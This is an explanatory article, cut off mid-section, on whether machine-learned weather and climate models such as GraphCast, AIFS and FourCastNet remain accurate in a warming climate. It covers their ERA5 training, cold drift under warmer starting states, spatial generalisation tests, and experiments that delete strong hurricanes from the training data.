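# Can machine-learned weather and climate models be trusted in a warming climate?

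## How learned weather and climate models work, and why warming tests them

Weather forecasts and climate projections come from computer models of the atmosphere. Since the 1950s nearly all of these have been physics-based models, which solve equations for the atmosphere's motion, heat and moisture step by step through time. Learned models have come into use in the past few years. A learned model is a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, trained to reproduce the patterns in several decades of past weather. Learned models now match or beat physics-based ones on many forecast scores with a small fraction of the computing power, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2026) runs one of each every day.

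Weather emulators are learned models that forecast the coming days from a known starting state, while climate emulators run for years or decades and should reproduce the statistics of weather (averages, variability, extremes) under given conditions. Hybrid models keep part of the physical equations and learn the rest.

All learned weather and climate models are trained on data from the past, when the climate was cooler. By the time a model is first used, the climate already differs from its training data, and the gap widens each year. How well the model performs in the warmer climate depends on what it computes and which parts of that computation warming disrupts.

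### How each kind of model takes a step

Both kinds of model divide the atmosphere into a grid and store a list of numbers for each cell: temperature, wind, humidity and so on. ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System, has cells about 9 km wide stacked in 137 layers, according to ECMWF's table of its configurations. Call the full set of numbers at one moment the state, $x_t$. A physics-based model works out how fast each number is changing and moves it forward a little:

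$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t\, F(x_t, c_t)$$

$F$ stands for the physical equations (Newton's second law for air on a rotating planet, plus conservation of energy, mass and water), and $c_t$ for outside conditions such as incoming sunlight and the concentration of carbon dioxide. The time step $\Delta t$ lasts minutes, so a ten-day forecast takes more than a thousand steps. Schemes used in practice are more sophisticated than this one line. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation*, for instance, describes a scheme that can take much longer steps because it traces where each parcel of air has come from.

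Many processes are too small for the grid, including the formation of raindrops and most of the air motion inside a thunderstorm. A physics-based model represents these with parameterisations, formulas that estimate their combined effect on a whole cell from the cell's average conditions. Modellers tune some constants in those formulas to observations of the present climate, so a physics-based model has a fitted part too. The model also exchanges heat and water with other models. ECMWF's guide for forecasters lists separate ones for the land surface, lakes, waves, ocean and sea ice.

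GraphCast, a weather emulator from Google DeepMind, shows how a learned model does the same job. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe a grid of 0.25° in latitude and longitude, about 28 km at the equator, with 1,038,240 points. At each point the model holds five surface variables and six more at each of 37 pressure levels, 227 numbers in all, which makes some 236 million for the globe. The network takes the current state and the one from six hours earlier and puts out the change over the next six hours:

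$$\hat{x}_{t+6\mathrm{h}} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t,\, x_{t-6\mathrm{h}})$$

The hat marks a prediction, and $\theta$ stands for the network's 36.7 million adjustable numbers. One pass through the network predicts how the state changes over six hours, without explicitly computing pressure forces or cloud condensation.

To look further ahead, the program feeds its prediction back in as the next input. A ten-day forecast takes forty passes. Modellers usually call a long chain of passes a rollout, and they call the time between a forecast's start and the moment it predicts the lead time. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip. When Lam and colleagues compared the two, ECMWF's physics-based forecast took about an hour on a cluster of 11,664 processor cores, though on a finer grid.

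The most important difference between the two equations for a warming climate is the missing $c_t$. GraphCast's inputs are the weather, the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, the time of day and year, and a few fixed facts about each point, such as its height and whether it is land or sea. It has no input for carbon dioxide, sea ice or changes in land use.

### Training on ERA5

Most learned models train on ERA5, a reanalysis (a gridded reconstruction of past weather). According to ECMWF, it provides hourly values from January 1940 onward on a 31 km grid with 137 levels up to a height of 80 km. Observations have never covered the atmosphere that completely, so ECMWF fills the gaps with a fixed version of its physics-based model that entered service in March 2016. It runs the model in twelve-hour windows and corrects it towards the observations in each one, weighting both according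 to their estimated errors.

So a learned model's training data is partly the output of a physics-based model. In their review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out that learned forecasts also rely on physics-based systems for their starting states, and conclude that if the physics-based models deteriorated, the learned ones would too. ERA5 also has errors. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes one of ECMWF's learned models, mentions a known warm bias in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that ECMWF has begun producing ERA5's successor.

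Training is a long series of small corrections. The computer takes a past state, lets the network predict the following one, measures the miss against ERA5, and nudges every adjustable number in the direction that would have made the miss smaller. GraphCast's measure of the miss, averaged over a batch of 32 starting dates, is a weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{j} s_j\, w_j\, a_i \left(\hat{x}^{\,\tau}_{i,j} - x^{\,\tau}_{i,j}\right)^2$$

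The sums run over $T$ forecast steps, $N$ grid points and all the variables $j$. The factor $a_i$ accounts for the area of each cell, since cells shrink towards the poles. The factor $s_j$ makes variables with different units comparable by dividing by how much each usually changes in six hours. The designers choose the weights $w_j$. Lam and colleagues gave air temperature two metres above the ground a weight of 1.0 and the other surface variables 0.1 each. They weighted the upper levels in proportion to pressure, so the thin air at high altitude counts for little.

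They first trained the network for 300,000 updates on single six-hour steps. They then trained it for 11,000 updates on rollouts that grew from two steps to twelve, so that it also learned to work from its own imperfect output. ECMWF's learned system, AIFS, follows a similar plan. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes 260,000 steps of pre-training on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, then about 7,900 steps on rollouts of up to 72 hours, using ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2022. These analyses are the best estimates of the atmosphere made for daily forecasting. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) argues for ending on recent years on the grounds that this aligns the model with the current climate.

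A model trained on squared error tends towards the mean of the possible futures, which makes it accurate on average but mutes small-scale detail and extremes, as Beucler and colleagues explain. For example, a storm might pass either north or south of a city, with nothing in the starting state to show which. A sharp forecast of the wrong track is penalised twice, once for putting a storm where there was none and once for missing the real one. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, a weak storm spread over both tracks. Newer weather emulators avoid much of this blurring by producing many sharp forecasts instead of one.

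### Scoring a model: RMSE, bias and the held-out period

A model can reproduce its training data and still fail on new days, so developers test it on years kept out of training, called the held-out period. Lam and colleagues developed GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017 and did not look at later data until the design was final. In tests on 2018, GraphCast had lower error than ECMWF's best single forecast on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

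The usual measure of error is the root mean square error, or RMSE:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2}$$

Studies differ on whether they average over forecasts before or after taking the square root in the RMSE, which shifts the numbers slightly. Bias is the mean of $\hat{x} - x$ and shows whether a model runs too warm or too cold. A model can have a lower RMSE than another but a larger bias. Errors of +2, −2, +2 and −2 K have zero bias and an RMSE of 2 K, while four errors of −0.5 K have a bias of −0.5 K and an RMSE of 0.5 K.

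When the square root is taken after all the averaging, the square of the RMSE equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors. Removing a bias of −0.35 K from a forecast with an RMSE of 2 K would lower the RMSE by only about 1.5%. A forecast can therefore score very well despite a cold bias of a third of a degree, which is serious for any statement about climate.

Biases of about that size do occur. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, examined forecasts by two weather emulators, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, for the five northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025. The emulators' training data end in 2015 and 2017 respectively and centre on the late 1990s. Over land outside Greenland and Antarctica, FourCastNet ran 0.35 K too cold two days ahead and 0.45 K too cold nine days ahead. Pangu-Weather ran 0.26 K too cold at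 two days and 0.07 K too cold at nine. Mean temperatures in the forecasts most resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier.

The forecasts started from the American weather service's analyses, but Landsberg and Barnes scored them against ERA5, which describes the same weather slightly differently. Part of the offset may come from that difference. *AIFS-SUBS* treats a similar mismatch, between ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, as a risk for a model trained on one and started from the other.

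Testing a model on a held-out period shows whether it works on days it did not train on. But those years directly follow the training years, so their climate is nearly the same, and a good score on them is little evidence of how the model would perform in a climate two or four degrees warmer.

### Forecasting in a warmer world and projecting one

People often confuse two questions about learned models and warming, which I will call the forecasting question and the projection question.

 

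A model forecasting in a warmer climate starts from that climate's actual weather and predicts the following week. For a projection, the model has to predict what the warmer climate will be like without any weather from it to start from.

In forecasting, the starting state already contains most of the warming. The air is already warmer and moister, and the model only has to predict how it moves and changes over a few days. Leaving carbon dioxide out of the model hardly matters over so short a period. Doubling the gas traps roughly 4 watts per square metre, and the column of air above a square metre needs about 10 million joules to warm by one degree. Over ten days, 4 watts add up to 3.5 million joules, so even if all of that heat stayed in the air, the forecast would be off by about a third of a degree. The real change in carbon dioxide since the training years is much smaller than a doubling.

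Over decades, the same few watts determine how the climate changes. The starting state stops mattering after a few weeks, because small errors in it grow until they overwhelm the forecast. The forced response, which is the change in climate caused by an outside influence such as carbon dioxide rather than by natural variation, remains predictable. Physics-based models compute it by raising the carbon dioxide concentration in their radiation formulas and letting the ocean, ice and air adjust. A model that learned only from observed weather has no such input to change and no examples of the result. William Collins, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, told Tandon (2026), in *Experts*, that climate "represents a future for which we do not have data".

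A model that forecasts weather well can still simulate climate poorly, because small errors can add up over many steps. An error of 0.001 K in each six-hour step adds up to 0.04 K over a ten-day forecast, which is too small to notice. Over a year of 1,460 steps, it would reach about 1.5 K if nothing opposed the drift. Beucler and colleagues warn that a lower short-range error does not guarantee a smaller climate bias or a more accurate forced response.

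A prescribed-ocean run falls between the two cases. It simulates the atmosphere with sea surface temperature and sea ice as inputs, so the ocean's share of the warming is given and the model has to predict how the air and land respond. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, set up a common experiment of this type for eight learned models. Each model trains on ERA5 for 1979 to 2014, then simulates 1979 to 2024 from observed monthly ocean conditions, with the last ten years held out from training. The researchers also asked for uniform warming tests, which repeat the run with every sea surface temperature raised by 2 K or 4 K.

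### Two ways for conditions to change

Warming can make a learned model less accurate by changing its inputs or by changing the relation between inputs and outputs. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the exchange of carbon and water between land and air, uses the standard notation. Here $P(X)$ describes how often each input $X$ occurs, and $P(Y|X)$ describes the correct outputs $Y$ for a given input.

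An input shift is a change in $P(X)$. Temperatures can rise beyond anything in the training data, or familiar values can occur in new combinations. For example, a town may have had days of 38 °C and very humid days, but never a day that was both. Inputs of either kind are out-of-distribution. The neural network still returns an answer for them, but training has not constrained that answer. To measure the size of an input shift, *FLUXtrapolation* trains a second program to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. The more accurate the program is, the larger the shift.

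Climate emulators tend to make larger errors the further test conditions are from their training conditions, but only loosely. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) compared emulators' errors with this distance and found positive correlations in every grouping, from 0.21 for models trained on northern autumns to 0.57 for the northern mid-latitudes. Even the highest correlation leaves about two thirds of the variation in error unexplained.

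A relation shift is a change in $P(Y|X)$: the same input now leads to a different output. This sounds impossible, since warming does not alter the laws of physics. It happens because the inputs are incomplete. Suppose the true rule is $y = g(x, c)$, where $x$ is the weather the model receives and $c$ is something it does not, such as carbon dioxide, sea ice or land use. Training can then only recover an average over the values of $c$ that went with each $x$ in the past:

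$$f(x) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{past}}\left[\, g(x,c) \mid x \,\right]$$

If $c$ changes, the best answer for a given $x$ changes too, even though $g$ stays the same. For example, cold, still air over the Arctic Ocean stays cold above thick ice but warms quickly above open water, and GraphCast has no input that records which lies below. As the ice retreats, the average that fit past conditions becomes too cold. Similarly, replacing forest with farmland changes how much water the ground gives off on an otherwise identical summer day.

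The error is often smaller than the formula suggests, because the weather partly reflects the missing quantity. For example, air that has spent a day above open water is already warmer and damper than air above ice. These signs can also mislead a model that relies on them in place of a cause they merely accompanied in the past. Beucler and colleagues stress that the historical record is of little help here, because it contains one slow warming during which greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences all changed together.

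Adding carbon dioxide as an input does not necessarily solve the problem. Henn and colleagues left it out of their experiment because its concentration rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and learn when particular El Niños, the episodic warmings of the tropical Pacific, occurred. Physics-based models also face relation shifts, because their parameterisations are tuned to today's clouds, and nobody can check them against a climate that has not happened yet. Their advantage is that they calculate carbon dioxide's effect on radiation in a way that holds at any concentration.

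### What a shifted bell curve does to the training data

Suppose that daily summer temperatures in one place follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that warming raises the mean by one standard deviation without changing the shape. Before the warming, the probability of a day hotter than three standard deviations above the mean was 0.135%. That same temperature is now only two standard deviations above the new mean, so the probability of exceeding it is 2.3%, about 17 times as high. In a 90-day summer, such days go from about one every eight years to about two every summer.

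Further out the factor grows. A day beyond the old four-sigma mark becomes about 43 times as frequent:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the old mean | Chance per day before | Chance per day after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.135% | 43 |

GraphCast's 39 training years contain about 3,500 summer days for any one place. At the old rate, the expected number of days hotter than four standard deviations above the old mean is 0.1, so the record most likely has none. At the new rate, the next 39 years would have four or five. Days colder than three standard deviations below the old mean become 43 times rarer, but the training data still include them at the old rate.

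The example overstates the scarcity, because real temperatures are not exactly normally distributed, hot days come in runs, and a network can learn from data on similar places. Still, Landsberg and Barnes counted two to three times as many training examples cold enough to fall in the coldest tenth of recent winter temperatures as examples hot enough to fall in the hottest tenth. The hottest tenth of FourCastNet's forecasts nine days ahead was also 0.91 K too cold, while the coldest tenth had almost no bias.

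Landsberg and Barnes attribute this to the shortage of hot examples, but smoothing could produce much the same pattern. A forecast that shrinks towards the average makes hot days too cool and cold days too warm. With a general cold bias of 0.45 K as well, the errors would roughly cancel at the cold end and double at the hot end, which is close to what they found.

### Physical yardsticks for a warmer world

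No observations exist of a world 4 K warmer, so researchers test learned models for that climate in two other ways. In a perfect-model test, a physics-based model supplies both the training data and the results the learned model is judged against. Researchers can also check for a small set of responses that follow from well-understood physics and that any credible model of a warmer atmosphere should show.

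Land warms more than ocean. Over the sea, much of the extra energy evaporates water, while land dries out and has less water to evaporate, so more of the energy heats the surface and the air above it. Henn and colleagues find the strongest warming trends in ERA5 over land and in the Arctic. Even in a uniform warming test, which changes only the ocean's temperature, land should warm by more than the 2 K or 4 K added to the sea.

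Warmer air can hold more water vapour. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation gives the fractional rise in saturation vapour pressure $e_s$ per degree:

$$\frac{1}{e_s}\frac{de_s}{dT} = \frac{L}{R_v T^2}$$

The saturation vapour pressure of water rises by a fraction $L/(R_v T^2)$ per kelvin of warming, where $L = 2.5 \times 10^6$ joules per kilogram is the heat of evaporation, $R_v = 461$ joules per kilogram per kelvin is the gas constant of water vapour, and $T$ is the temperature. At 280 K this is 6.9%, usually rounded to 7%. Over 4 K the increases compound to about 31%. Relative humidity over the oceans changes little as the climate warms, so the actual amount of vapour should rise at close to 7% per kelvin.

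Adding carbon dioxide warms the surface but cools the stratosphere, the layer that begins some 10 to 15 km up. Ozone heats the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, and carbon dioxide there loses heat by radiating it to space. With more carbon dioxide, the stratosphere radiates more at any given temperature, so it settles at a lower one. A brighter sun would warm both the surface and the stratosphere, and a warmer ocean under unchanged carbon dioxide would not produce the same deep stratospheric cooling, so the stratosphere is a good place to check whether a model responds to the gas itself. GraphCast's training penalized errors there least, with the levels at 50 hPa and above, roughly 20 km up and higher, carrying 0.66% of the total weight in its training error.

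## Ten-day forecasts started from colder and warmer climates

Researchers can test a weather emulator in another climate by starting it from that climate's atmosphere, running it for ten days and comparing the forecast with what that atmosphere did next. *Robustness of AI-based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) tested three models this way: version 0.2.1 of ECMWF's AIFS, the operational version of GraphCast, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. All three had trained on ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 or 2018, and the team, most of whom worked at ECMWF, ran them without retraining. ECMWF has since replaced that version of AIFS (*AIFS Single 1.1.0* (2026) describes a successor), so this is an early result about the models of 2024.

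### One year from each of three climates

The team started a ten-day forecast at noon UTC on every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049, for a total of 1,095 forecasts per model. The 2049 weather came from IFS-FESOM, a physics-based simulation that combines the atmospheric model of ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) with an ocean model. The simulated 2049 is about 2.9 K warmer than the pre-industrial climate and 1.5 K warmer than 2023. Starting states for 2023 came from ECMWF's operational analysis and those for 1955 from ERA5. The year 1955 was about 1.4 K colder than 2023 and stands in for the pre-industrial climate, which has no adequate global weather record. Even for 1955, ERA5 had only about 5,000 land observations a day, compared with an average of 10,000 to 20,000 for 1979 to 2020.

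Rackow and colleagues scored the forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground against the dataset that supplied each starting state. The RMSE grew about as fast in 2049 as in 2023, and AIFS was even slightly more accurate over the first two days in 2049. Errors were larger in 1955, though the forecasts still had skill. The team called this performance astonishing and took it as a sign that the large-scale motions behind the weather, such as Rossby waves, the long meanders of the jet stream, work much the same way in a warmer climate.

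The global average temperature of the forecasts held up less well. The table gives its approximate drift away from the reference over ten days.

| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS 0.2.1 | +0.3 K | about 0 | −0.4 K |
| GraphCast | +0.3 K | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 K | −0.3 K | −0.7 K |

The 2049 forecasts cooled by 0.04 K a day in AIFS and 0.07 K a day in Pangu-Weather, towards the climate of the models' training data. As explained earlier, biases this small add little to the RMSE.

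### Why a forecast drifts back

A simple calculation shows how training on a past climate can produce such a drift. Write the starting temperature at some place as $\mu + \Delta + a$, where $\mu$ is the normal value in the training climate, $\Delta$ is the warming since then and $a$ is the day's departure from normal because of the weather. Weather departures fade, so that after ten days only a fraction $r$ remains on average. The best forecast is then $\mu + \Delta + r a$. A model that cannot tell lasting warmth from a passing warm spell lets both fade and forecasts $\mu + r(\Delta + a)$. Its bias is

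$$\text{bias} = -(1 - r)\,\Delta$$

This is negative in a warmer climate and positive in a colder one, as AIFS's drifts were. If AIFS had completely confused the two, it would have lost most of the warming, because little of a local weather departure survives ten days and $r$ is therefore small. It lost 0.4 K, while 2049 is more than 1.5 K warmer than its training climate, so it carried most of the extra warmth forward. The missing carbon dioxide input cannot account for much of the loss, because the gas adds too little heat in ten days, as estimated earlier.

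The explanation only partly fits Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts cooled by 0.03 K a day in both 1955 and 2023, mostly over the ocean, so part of the cooling does not depend on the starting climate. Subtracting that constant cooling from the 2049 rate leaves 0.04 K a day, the same as AIFS. But subtracting it from the 1955 rate leaves no drift, whereas the calculation predicts warming.

### How GraphCast's errors cancelled

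GraphCast has the smallest global bias of the three models in 2049 because its errors over land and ocean cancelled in the average. Its forecasts cooled over land in much the same places as the other two models' did, and warmed strongly over the tropical oceans. Land covers about 29% of the globe, so a cooling of 1 K over all land would roughly cancel a warming of 0.4 K over all ocean. AIFS has a larger global bias but stayed closer to the reference over most of the ocean. GraphCast's global bias is therefore a poor guide to its temperature errors in a particular country.

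Over land, the maps of drift resemble a map of the difference between the 2023 and 2049 climates. Both show the same contrasts across North and South America, for example, and the same horseshoe shape over Asia. The forecasts lost the most warmth roughly where the climate had warmed most. Rackow and colleagues emphasize the pattern rather than its size, because two single years also differ by chance.

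### Missing ice and missing soil

All three emulators cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica. In the simulation, this sea has lost much of its ice by 2049 and the air above it is much warmer. The emulators have no input for ice, so their forecasts moved back towards the temperatures of the training years, when there was more ice. This is an example of the relation shift described earlier. AIFS made a milder error of this kind in the real weather of 2023, when it ran too cold in polar regions where sea ice was unusually low.

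Missing land data is a similar problem. Dry soil makes heatwaves hotter, and Rackow and colleagues doubt that a network can infer soil moisture from its other inputs. *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves* (2024) also lists the lack of land and ocean components as a key limitation of atmosphere-only learned models, because it excludes feedbacks from the surface. In *AI-based weather models* (2024), its statement on the 2024 experiment, ECMWF attributed the drifts partly to missing ice and land data and said that the models need retraining and recalibration before they can help estimate the uncertainty of climate projections.

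The ice explanation is convincing for the Weddell Sea, where the cooling occurs where the ice has disappeared. The soil explanation is more conjectural, because the team did not compare models with and without soil inputs. Missing inputs are probably not the whole cause, because in preliminary runs an earlier version of AIFS, with a different network design and coarser training data, cooled even more in 2049.

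### What a good score in 2049 is worth

The 2049 forecasts were scored against output from IFS-FESOM, which shares a source with the models under test. It contains ECMWF's atmosphere model, the IFS, and developers had fine-tuned both AIFS and GraphCast on IFS data. Rackow and colleagues suspect that this is why AIFS scored so well in the first two days of these forecasts. Pangu-Weather had no such fine-tuning, but it learned from ERA5, which an older version of the IFS produced.

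A low RMSE in 2049 shows that the emulators can stay close to the IFS in a warmer climate. If the IFS is wrong about how clouds or thunderstorms behave in that climate, an emulator that copies the mistake scores better than one that simulates them correctly. Rackow and colleagues recommend repeating the test with future states from other climate models.

The relationship does not undermine the finding of a cold drift, because similarity to the reference should make forecasts look better. To check whether the drift came from switching between three kinds of reference data, the team also ran the emulators on 2020, 2025 and 2049 from the same simulation. The strong cold bias appeared only in 2049.

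The warming in the test is also fairly small. In the middle latitudes, temperatures often swing by several degrees from one day to the next, so most local weather in a world 1.5 K warmer than 2023 falls within the range of the training data. Tropical ocean temperatures vary much less, so the same warming can push them outside that range. That may be why GraphCast went wrong there, though nobody has shown it. The experiment provides little evidence about how the models would perform in a world 4 K warmer, or in long simulations over a warmed ocean, where the learned models that Henn and colleagues compared produced diverging results.

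### Recent winters that look like older ones

Forecasts of past weather can be checked against what actually happened instead of against a simulation. In the recent winters that Landsberg and Barnes examined, the forecasts of FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier over land as a whole, and of 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. Using the temperature from nine days before as the forecast gave almost exactly the right climate.

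A slow drift like the one in the 2049 test explains little of this lag, because most of FourCastNet's cold bias was already present on day two and Pangu-Weather's shrank over the following week. Either the forecasts shifted towards the older climate almost immediately, or part of the cold bias comes from the mismatch between the starting analyses and ERA5.

Pangu-Weather, like FourCastNet, did worst on the hottest days. Its nine-day forecasts were 0.34 K too cold for the hottest tenth of temperatures and 0.12 K too warm for the coldest tenth, as smoothing towards the average would produce. Studies disagree on whether learned models also fall short on record-breaking heat. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, reports that physics-based models do better, while *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026)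 reports that newer learned models do.

Landsberg and Barnes also tested a third model, ACE2, a climate emulator from the research institute Ai2 that does receive carbon dioxide as an input. Its training data were ERA5 for 1940 to 1995, 2011 to 2019 and 2021 to 2022. Landsberg and Barnes ran it five times from 1940 and examined 1996 to 2010, which its training had skipped. Its winter land temperatures were 0.35 K too low and again resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier, or about 30 years earlier in the eastern United States. Smoothing cannot explain this, because the largest errors were on the coldest days, which came out too cold, and smoothing would have made them too warm.

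Landsberg and Barnes trace ACE2's errors to the pattern of past warming. Over much of the northern hemisphere the coldest winter days have warmed faster than the hottest, and ACE2's errors were largest in the regions, seasons and parts of the temperature range that had warmed most. Its training data also included years warmer than the ones it got wrong, so it did not have to extrapolate. Its lag is therefore a pull towards the average of the training years.

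Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, tracked the accuracy of a single model over a much longer period. They trained Aurora, a weather emulator with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, on ERA5 for 1959 to 1968 only and then ran it unchanged over 1969 to 2022. The mean squared error of its six-hour temperature forecasts rose from about 0.30 to 0.37 K², an 11% rise in RMSE. The error was larger in years whose temperatures differed more from those of the training decade, with a correlation of 0.84. The error of a version that kept adjusting to its latest errors stayed near 0.25 K², an early sign that learning from recent weather helps. Warming may not be the only cause of the rise, because satellites transformed the observations behind ERA5 over the same decades. The link between climate shift and error also varied considerably between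 weather variables.

### Adding or removing warmth in a single storm

Other researchers alter the starting state of one real event to see how a different climate would have changed it. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) did this for the February 2017 storm that contributed to the spillway emergency at Oroville Dam in California. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet tended to respond more weakly to the imposed temperature change than a physics-based model did, especially for a late-21st-century climate. In *WIND* (2026), a learned model that started from a warmer, wetter state drifted back towards its training climate and underestimated the extreme event. Correcting the global average at every step kept the model warm. This makes the method useful for simulating a storm in a given climate, but the user has to impose the warming.

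Colder starting states are an easier test for a learned model than warmer ones, since a cooler world is closer to its training data. In the conference abstract *Forecast-based Attribution of Climate Change Signals in High-Impact Extratropical Cyclones*, Jiménez-Esteve, Barriopedro and García-Herrera (2026) compared forecasts of two European storms with forecasts from starting states that had past warming removed. Four learned models agreed on how warming had changed the storms' moisture, and the regional increase in rain in AIFS was close to the 7% per kelvin of the Clausius–Clapeyron relation. The models agreed less about winds and circulation.

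### Errors higher in the atmosphere

Rackow and colleagues focused on temperature near the ground. Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026), in *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, a conference abstract from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, repeated the design with the same three years and checked whether forecasts keep a realistic structure from the surface to the stratosphere. They tested AIFS, GraphCast, GenCast (a Google model that produces many possible forecasts) and NeuralGCM (a hybrid model, also from Google). They measured $R^2$, the share of the real variation that a forecast reproduces, where 1 is perfect.

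On the conference poster, Amiramjadi and colleagues show that errors near the surface grew at similar rates in all three climates, as in the earlier result. Surface scores alone don't show that skill in the 1955 and 2049 climates fell sharply in roughly the lowest kilometre of air and above the 200 hPa level, about 12 km up, and most of all near the poles. In the cross-sections by latitude and height, GenCast had lost nearly all its skill by day ten in the 2049 climate, while NeuralGCM and GraphCast kept some in the tropics below the stratosphere.

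NeuralGCM drifted least, and the poster attributes this to the physical equations in the model's core. That may be right, but NeuralGCM also had 37 vertical levels reaching up to 1 hPa, while the other three models had 13 and stopped at 50 hPa. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of the equations from that of a taller, finer vertical grid.

The Karlsruhe results also differ in places from those of the 2024 study. GraphCast drifted cold in 2049, mainly over northern land in summer, whereas Rackow and colleagues found almost no global drift. This may be because the Karlsruhe team used a coarser GraphCast, trained only on ERA5 and without the fine-tuning on ECMWF's newer data. The Karlsruhe abstract describes AIFS as one of the two most stable models, but the poster shows it cooling in 2049, as it did in the 2024 study.

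### Mirroring the planet

In another conference abstract, *Spatial Generalization Tests for Machine Learning-based Weather Models*, Höver, Klöwer and colleagues (2026) describe a test that involves no warming. They flipped all the inputs north to south or east to west, or rotated them by 180° of longitude, and kept the rest of the set-up physically consistent. Because the laws of physics are the same everywhere, a model that had learned them should give its usual forecast in the new position, apart from rounding errors. Both the fully learned and the hybrid models failed and produced unphysical results. Höver and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned relationships tied to particular places instead of general physics. The abstract doesn't give scores or name the models, so it is unclear how badly each one failed.

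The hybrids' failure is more surprising. *Machine learning in atmospheric models with generalization in space and time*, a project page on the same idea, explains why a hybrid like NeuralGCM might pass the test. The learned part of such a model works on one vertical column of air at a time without information about the column's location, so what it learns from a Spanish winter could apply to a British summer.

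The three versions of the test differ in fairness. A planet reversed from east to west has the same weather only if it also spins the other way, and a fully learned model has no input for the spin. Turning the planet by 180° needs no such change, so failing that version is stronger evidence that the model has memorised locations.

Memorising places can improve forecasts in today's climate by letting a network make up for inputs it lacks, such as soil type or the usual extent of sea ice. It doesn't necessarily ruin forecasts in a warmer climate, because the continents and mountains stay where they are. GraphCast and AIFS kept their RMSE in 2049, whether or not they would pass the mirror test. Memorising places does the most harm where the surface changes, such as where farmland replaces forest or the Weddell Sea loses its ice.

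## Hurricanes removed from the training data

Forecasts started from a warmer climate mostly test ordinary weather. The most damaging events are rare, and warming will bring some that are stronger than any on record. Climate scientists call an event that is physically possible but missing from the record a gray swan. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong hurricanes from the training data of FourCastNet, one of the emulators whose forecasts were too cold in recent winters. They then tested whether it could still forecast such storms.

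"Hurricane" and "typhoon" are regional names for tropical cyclones. Forecasters rank these storms by wind speed from Category 1 to Category 5, which starts at 252 km/h.

### Why delete storms instead of waiting for one

Real gray swan storms are poor tests of a model. Five to seven Category 5 storms form worldwide each year, so training data from 1979 to 2015 include many of them, and a new one is seldom unlike all the others. If a model fails to forecast an unprecedented storm, that is a single case with several possible causes, such as a poor starting state or a storm that no model could have predicted. If the forecast succeeds, the training data may have included a similar storm elsewhere in the world.

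Deleting data removes most of this ambiguity, because copies of the same network forecast the same storms from the same starting states and differ only in their training data. Each copy has to be trained from scratch, since an existing model has already learned from those storms. Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet 25 times, and each run took about a week on four high-end graphics processors.

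The team measured a storm's strength by the sea-level air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm gets stronger. Normal pressure is about 1,013 hPa. In ERA5, the median Category 3 storm has a central pressure of 987 hPa, so the team treated anything below 988 hPa in the tropics as a strong storm (Category 3 to 5). They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Twenty storms from 2018 to 2023 met that condition.

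The team then built five training sets from the six-hourly snapshots of the global atmosphere for 1979 to 2015:

| Version of FourCastNet | Snapshots removed | Share of the data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 0 |
| No strong storms | Those with a strong tropical cyclone anywhere | 25% |
| Random removal | Random ones without a strong tropical cyclone | 25% |
| No strong Pacific storms | Those with a strong cyclone in the western Pacific | About 13% |
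| No strong Atlantic storms | Those with a strong cyclone in the North Atlantic | About 2% |

The random-removal version tests whether a smaller training set by itself worsens the forecasts. For each version, the team trained five networks from different random starting values and ran each from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts per storm.

### The storms that did not strengthen

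The model trained without strong storms was about as accurate on ordinary weather as the one trained on all the data. Their RMSE was similar for the whole globe and for the tropics, and they did equally well on Category 1 and 2 storms. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well. Those paths depend mainly on large-scale winds.

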